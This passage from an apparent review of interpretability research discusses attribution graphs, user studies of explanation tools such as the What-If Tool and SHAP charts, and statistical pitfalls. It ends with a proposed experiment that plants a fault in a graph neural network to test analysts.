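The replacement model may compute the same output as the original model in a different way. Interventions are the main check on this because they take place in the original model, and Ameisen and colleagues found the results generally consistent with their graphs, with some deviations. However, their interventions keep the attention weights fixed, just as the graphs do, so they cannot reveal a mistake about attention. For example, in a graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the word "National" has hardly any influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by directing attention, which the graph leaves out. For each group of features they suppressed in this example, they also chose the range of layers that reduced the output most, which made a visible effect more likely.

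Another objection is that an intervention can put the model into a state that no real input would produce. Heimersheim and Nanda reply that patching uses activations from a real run, which tends to keep the model closer to its normal states than setting them to zero. That defence is weaker for suppressed features, because JumpReLU never returns a negative number. Multiplying an active feature by −1 therefore gives it a value that the transcoder could not produce from any text. For rankers, even the inputs are unnatural, since few real documents end with a stray word such as "snowfall". Chen and colleagues report no significant difference when they added words in more natural contexts, but they describe this check as qualitative.

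People also have to interpret large graphs. Ameisen and colleagues tried to group features automatically, but no method covered all the cases they needed, and they found human-written labels generally more reliable than automatic ones. They argue that even imperfect labels reveal significant structure. An intervention can also show that a group of features affects the output, but not that the group's label is right. Two analysts could prune and group the same graph differently and each find interventions that support their account.

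Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs, and Neuronpedia hosts their joint account. In 2026, Neuronpedia listed Circuit-Motifs, a project that looks for small recurring patterns in the graphs, which could reduce the reliance on hand-made groups. The same update lists SynthSAEBench, a benchmark of 16,000 artificial features for sparse autoencoders, a related method of finding features. Because the true features are known, researchers can measure how many a method recovers, as they did with the houses planted in artificial graphs. The benchmark does not cover the edges between features.

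## Do these tools help people understand models?

Analysts can misinterpret a chart or an edit, and few developers of visual tools measure how often they do. Those who do may ask people to predict a model's output, find a planted fault or make decisions with the model's help, or they may only ask whether people found the tool useful or trusted it. A tool can improve one of these outcomes without improving the others.

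### How developers evaluate their own tools

In *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, Subramonyam and Hullman (2023) examined 52 papers on visual tools for machine learning, including those on the What-If Tool and GNNLens. Every paper contained a case study, in which the developers or an expert described what they found with the tool. Of the 52 papers, 65.4% reported users' opinions, but only eight (15.4%) measured how well people performed. Nineteen papers reported how a model changed after someone acted on a finding. Several teams asked the same few experts to advise on the design and then to judge the result.

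These figures leave out tools with no evaluation, because Subramonyam and Hullman included only papers with one. In Chatzimparmpas's broader sample of 542 papers, 196 had no evaluation. Another 132 had a standard user study, in which people solve set tasks while researchers record their accuracy and speed (*The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models*, 2022). Only 27 compared the tool with an alternative.

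A case study can prove that a tool made a discovery possible, as when users of the What-If Tool found the feature that never reached a production model. It can't show how often such discoveries happen, or whether the same expert would have found the fault with a few lines of code. It also rarely shows how long the search took. Subramonyam and Hullman found one paper whose authors mentioned exploring many analyses before choosing which to present.

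*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) displays several explanations of one model side by side so that users can see where they differ. The evidence is two case studies and the views of three specialists, who found the display useful for avoiding over-trust. The specialists may be right, but nobody measured whether they trusted wrong predictions less often with the display.

Xing and colleagues claim that their survey provides "unequivocal evidence" of the merits of visual analytics in machine learning. They recorded whether each paper reported an action that users took or only one they might take. These records help show what people do with the tools, but they are weak evidence of merit because the reports come from the tools' developers and most have no comparison group.

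### Finding planted faults

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicts income from census data, along with charts explaining it. Some saw charts of a generalised additive model, and others saw SHAP charts of a more complex model. The data contained four faults.

| Fault in the data | Data scientists who noticed it, out of 11 |
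|---|---|
| Age replaced by the average, 38, for 10% of high earners | 4 |
| Education included twice, once as a category and once as a number | 3 |
| Weekly hours sorted into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |

The 11 participants noticed a fault in 11 of 44 chances, even though Kaur and colleagues counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. Yet they rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One participant saw the spike at age 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

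Participants did better when a question pointed towards the problem. For example, ten doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would work today. The study had no group without charts, so it can't show whether the charts helped people find the other faults, made them complacent or had no effect.

### Answering questions about a model

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, added a group without explanation tools. They divided 119 machine-learning practitioners among five setups and asked each person five multiple-choice questions about a similar census dataset and model. One question asked which change to a person's features would reverse the prediction, which is what the What-If Tool is designed to show. The group without explanation tools had a programming notebook, some hints and a link to an explanation program, but had to write code for most charts.

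| Setup | Minutes spent on the questions | Correct answers | Mental effort, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook without explanation tools | 19.7 | 59% | 4.2 |
| Charts of an additive model | 3.9 | 44% | 3.3 |
| SHAP charts | 4.6 | 42% | 3.5 |
| Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard (interactive) | 3.3 | 41% | 4.5 |
| Google's What-If Tool (interactive) | 4.6 | 42% | 4.7 |

Kaur and colleagues found that the two interactive tools took more effort to use than the static charts and did not lead to more correct answers. They had expected interactive features to make people slow down and answer more accurately.

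The scores are worse than they look because two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so guessing would score 40% on average. Kaur and colleagues attribute the low scores to satisficing, or settling for the first answer that seems good enough, because people with the tools mostly chose answers designed to look plausible. But three of the five options were designed this way, so guessing would pick one of them 60% of the time. The What-If Tool group did so 65% of the time, so its answers fit careless guessing about as well as they fit a hasty reading of the charts.

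The result is also hard to interpret because the notebook group spent about four times as long on the questions as the What-If Tool group. People with ready-made explanations stopped early and did badly, but the experiment doesn't show what they would have understood after 20 minutes with the same tool. The notebook setup was also the hardest, and Kaur and colleagues added hints to discourage people from giving up. If the less committed participants gave up anyway, the notebook would have looked better than it was.

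The notebook group gave more accurate answers than the other groups but was less confident in them, and it was more cautious about using the model in practice.

An earlier experiment was more favourable to interaction. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019), Cheng, Wang and colleagues had 199 people use different interfaces to learn how an algorithm makes university admissions decisions. Liu, Lai and Tan report in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) that the participants understood the algorithm better with interactive explanations.

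The number of controls may partly explain the different results. Cheng and colleagues explained one algorithm to non-experts, whereas the What-If Tool is a general toolkit with several tabs. One of its users in the 2024 experiment complained of "a ton of colors + words + toggles". But the two experiments also differed in their participants, models and questions, so neither can show whether the number of controls affected the results.

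### Making decisions with a model's help

Someone can understand a model well and still make bad decisions, especially if the model is often wrong. Liu, Lai and Tan tested decisions directly, with 1,296 people recruited online for each of three tasks. Participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial in the first task, and whether a defendant would reoffend within two years in the second. In the third, they identified a person's profession from a short biography.

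The static version highlighted important features or words and showed the model's prediction. The interactive version also let people change a defendant's details with sliders and menus, or delete words from a biography, and see the new prediction. Participants studied up to six examples and then judged 20 new cases.

Interactive explanations did not lead to significantly more accurate decisions than static ones in any task. They also did not reduce over-trust, which Liu and colleagues measured as agreement with the model's wrong predictions. But on both tasks about defendants, people who could edit the details were more likely to say that the assistance was useful. The interactive versions took about 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the static ones.

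The lack of improvement is fairly convincing because Liu and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect small effects. However, the defendant tasks left little room for any explanation to help, because even a perfect understanding of the model would not let people reliably predict who would break the rules. In one of these tasks, the model was right for 68.4% of defendants similar to those in its training data, compared with 60.9% for people working alone. For defendants younger than any in the training data, the figures were 55.0% and 55.9%.

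People had more to gain from the model's help in the profession task, since the model was right for 84.1% of the biographies that resembled its training data and people alone were right for 63.5%. Seeing the model's predictions and highlighted words while deciding improved people's accuracy there, but being able to delete words did not improve it significantly further.

In a pilot study with 15 people, some ignored the editing controls unless prompted, while others played with them at length. One participant said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." In response, Liu and colleagues added a video of an example and a counter showing how often the person had used the controls, but they still found no gain in accuracy in the main experiment.

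Liu and colleagues also asked participants which features had influenced their decisions. In one dataset, people who had used interactive explanations named race and sex more often than those who had not. The researchers suggest that interaction may reinforce existing biases, but this part of the study was exploratory. Race was also among the three features most strongly correlated with reoffending in that dataset, so some participants may have noticed a real pattern.

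Newer studies of image models have focused on people's impressions. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), 24 people tried static and interactive explanations of a model that identifies birds. Interaction helped them find the information they wanted and explore the model beyond the immediate task, but some controls overwhelmed them. These impressions call for caution because, as the defendant tasks showed, people can find an interactive explanation more useful without performing better. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) asked people to rate their understanding but also tested them by having them choose between models.

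### Trust in polished charts

Kaur, Nori and colleagues followed their 2020 interviews with a survey of 197 data scientists to find out whether people notice when an explanation is nonsense. About half saw the normal charts, and the rest saw charts whose feature names had been rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important.

People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they did not accept every chart blindly. But they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, and no less willing to deploy the model. Few people in either group mentioned suspicion about the data, the model or the explanation tool. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model as ready for use.

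Comments from participants suggest how this happens. Some relied on a tool's reputation. One of the 11 data scientists interviewed didn't fully understand SHAP but reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Others invented explanations for what the chart showed. A survey participant approved of a model that predicted higher incomes for widowed people, arguing that they are more likely to inherit assets. People can justify almost any pattern this way, including one caused by a fault in the data.

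Experience may offer some protection, but the evidence conflicts. More experienced data scientists were less easily misled by the rearranged charts in the 2020 survey, but experience with machine learning or explanation tools did not prevent satisficing in the 2024 experiment.

### Striking results found by chance

Even an analyst who distrusts every chart can go wrong by trying many cases or edits and remembering only the most striking. A general conclusion drawn from those depends partly on luck, even if the model always returns the same output for the same input and the result of any single what-if edit does not.

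Suppose a model is wrong for 20% of people in every group, and an analyst checks 40 separate groups of 25 people. Any one group has about a 5% chance of containing nine or more errors, an apparent error rate of at least 36%. The chance that at least one of the 40 groups does so is

1 − 0.953⁴⁰ ≈ 0.85

Even if a model treats all groups alike, an analyst who regroups the data many times will probably find a group that the model seems to treat badly. A tool that makes regrouping quick helps the analyst find such a group sooner.

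Programs that try every edit have a related problem, because some edit always ranks first. If one removal in 100 shifts a group's share of the top positions by five percentage points for incidental reasons, a network of 734 people contains about seven such removals, so finding one is weak evidence.

None of the experiments above measured how often chance findings mislead users of what-if tools. The evidence is indirect. Developers rarely report how many analyses they tried before finding the one in their case study. Subramonyam and Hullman also found that only a couple of the 52 papers tested whether an insight held for other data or models.

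### Do the remedies work?

Interaction was meant to remedy superficial reading, but it failed to do so in the 2024 experiment. Instruction has not been enough either. In the 2020 study, data scientists received tutorials based on the tools' documentation, but few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

Simpler models may help a little. In the 2020 survey, people answered more questions correctly and with less effort using charts of the additive model than using SHAP charts. But in 2024, the two groups scored almost the same, 44% and 42%.

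A more promising idea is to have people write down their conclusion and then check it. Nuthalapati, Hinds and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing XAI Interpretation through a Reverse Mapping from Insights to Visualizations*, built a program that does this for a model of diabetes progression. A user might write that blood pressure raises the predicted progression for most patients. A language model turns this into a precise claim, that more patients have a positive attribution for blood pressure than a negative one. The program then highlights the relevant part of the chart or draws a more suitable chart. Here, the new chart shows that the claim is false.

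Of 25 people who tried the program online, 84% called the improved charts very helpful. When people had missed an error in a statement while using the original chart, they caught it 56% of the time after seeing the improved one. This is encouraging, but nobody in the study looked at the original chart a second time, which might also have exposed some errors. Although the two percentages measure different things, they suggest that people can find a chart very helpful and still overlook a mistake.

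In that program, people state their claim after looking at a chart. Stating a hypothesis before editing is a stricter safeguard, but none of these experiments tested it. The case for it is mainly statistical. If an analyst names one group in advance, the chance of seeing nine or more errors there by luck is only 5%, compared with an 85% chance of finding such a group somewhere among 40. Checking a surprising group again with 25 new people has the same effect as naming it in advance. Kaur and her co-authors followed this principle in both studies by registering their planned analyses before collecting or analysing the data. Software can also support this practice. Xing and colleagues mention HypoML, a visual tool for testing hypotheses about models.

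Some methods change how the model's advice is presented. Nuthalapati and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people made better independent decisions when the explanation contrasted the model's recommendation with the choice a person would probably have made, instead of only justifying the recommendation.

### How much of this evidence concerns graphs and rankings?

Almost none of these results come from graphs. The studies with planted faults, multiple-choice questions or tasks about defendants all used tabular data, and the others used text or images. GNNLens was the only tool for graph neural networks among the 52 tools that Subramonyam and Hullman covered. The expert interviews about GNNLens and the group review of Xie and colleagues' tool for ranked graphs collected only opinions.

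Nuthalapati and colleagues report that, in a drug-repurposing study by Wang and colleagues, people made significantly better decisions when explanations showed paths through the graph than when they used other displays. This supports choosing a display that suits the users' work, but it doesn't show whether editing the graph helps.

The evidence is somewhat better for ranking tools. The RankSHAP and FairFuse displays helped people perform better, but the small ShaRP study was inconclusive. These studies tested whether people could read a display, not whether they could investigate a model by changing its input.

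The results from tables might not hold for graphs. Editing could help more with a graph, because it is hard to work out mentally how deleting a link affects nodes several steps away. It could also help less, because there are far more edits to try and more charts to follow. Some practitioners struggled with the What-If Tool even when editing one row at a time.

### An experiment with a planted fault in a graph

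Researchers could test a tool directly by giving analysts a graph neural network with a known fault and checking whether they can find it with the tool. For example, they could link 100 papers on various subjects to one paper in a citation graph and label all 100 "Theory" in the training data. The model may then learn to classify any paper with that link as "Theory".

The researchers would first have to confirm that the model had learned this shortcut. If it had, adding the link to other papers should change the model's predictions for them to "Theory" much more often than adding a random link does. Without this check, an analyst who correctly reported that the link had no effect would be marked wrong.

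Participants should be people who have trained such networks but had no part in building the tool. The researchers would assign them at random to one of three setups:

- a programming notebook with the model and the graph
- a visual tool with linked charts and computed explanations, but no editing
- the same tool with the ability to add and remove links and nodes

Comparing the two versions of the tool would isolate the effect of editing. Comparing either version with the notebook would show whether the tool is worth using. Everyone should work for the same fixed time, to avoid the problem in the 2024 experiment. A fourth group could use the editor but write down the expected result before each edit, to test the untried remedy.

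The study would need many more people than the expert reviews of CorGIE and GNNLens had. Suppose 40% of analysts find the fault without editing and 60% find it with editing. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 95

A study would need fewer people if each person examined several models with different faults. If each person examined four faulty models, and the correlation between one person's results were 0.2, each group would need 95 × (1 + 3 × 0.2) / 4 = 38 people instead of 95. Three groups would need 114 people, about as many as Kaur and colleagues recruited in 2024.

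Some of the models should have no planted fault, so that the study can measure false alarms. If editing raised the share of faults found from 40% to 60% but also raised false alarms on sound models from 10% to 30%, the tool might only have made people more willing to report a fault. Assessors should judge whether each written diagnosis names the right link, without knowing which setup the person used. A vague suspicion of the "Theory" class would not be enough to repair the model.

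Participants should also predict the model's output for ten new edits and rate their confidence before seeing the answers. A group that found more faults but predicted no better would have learned to search the graph without gaining a general understanding of the model. If the group also became more confident, the tool would need a warning about over-trust.
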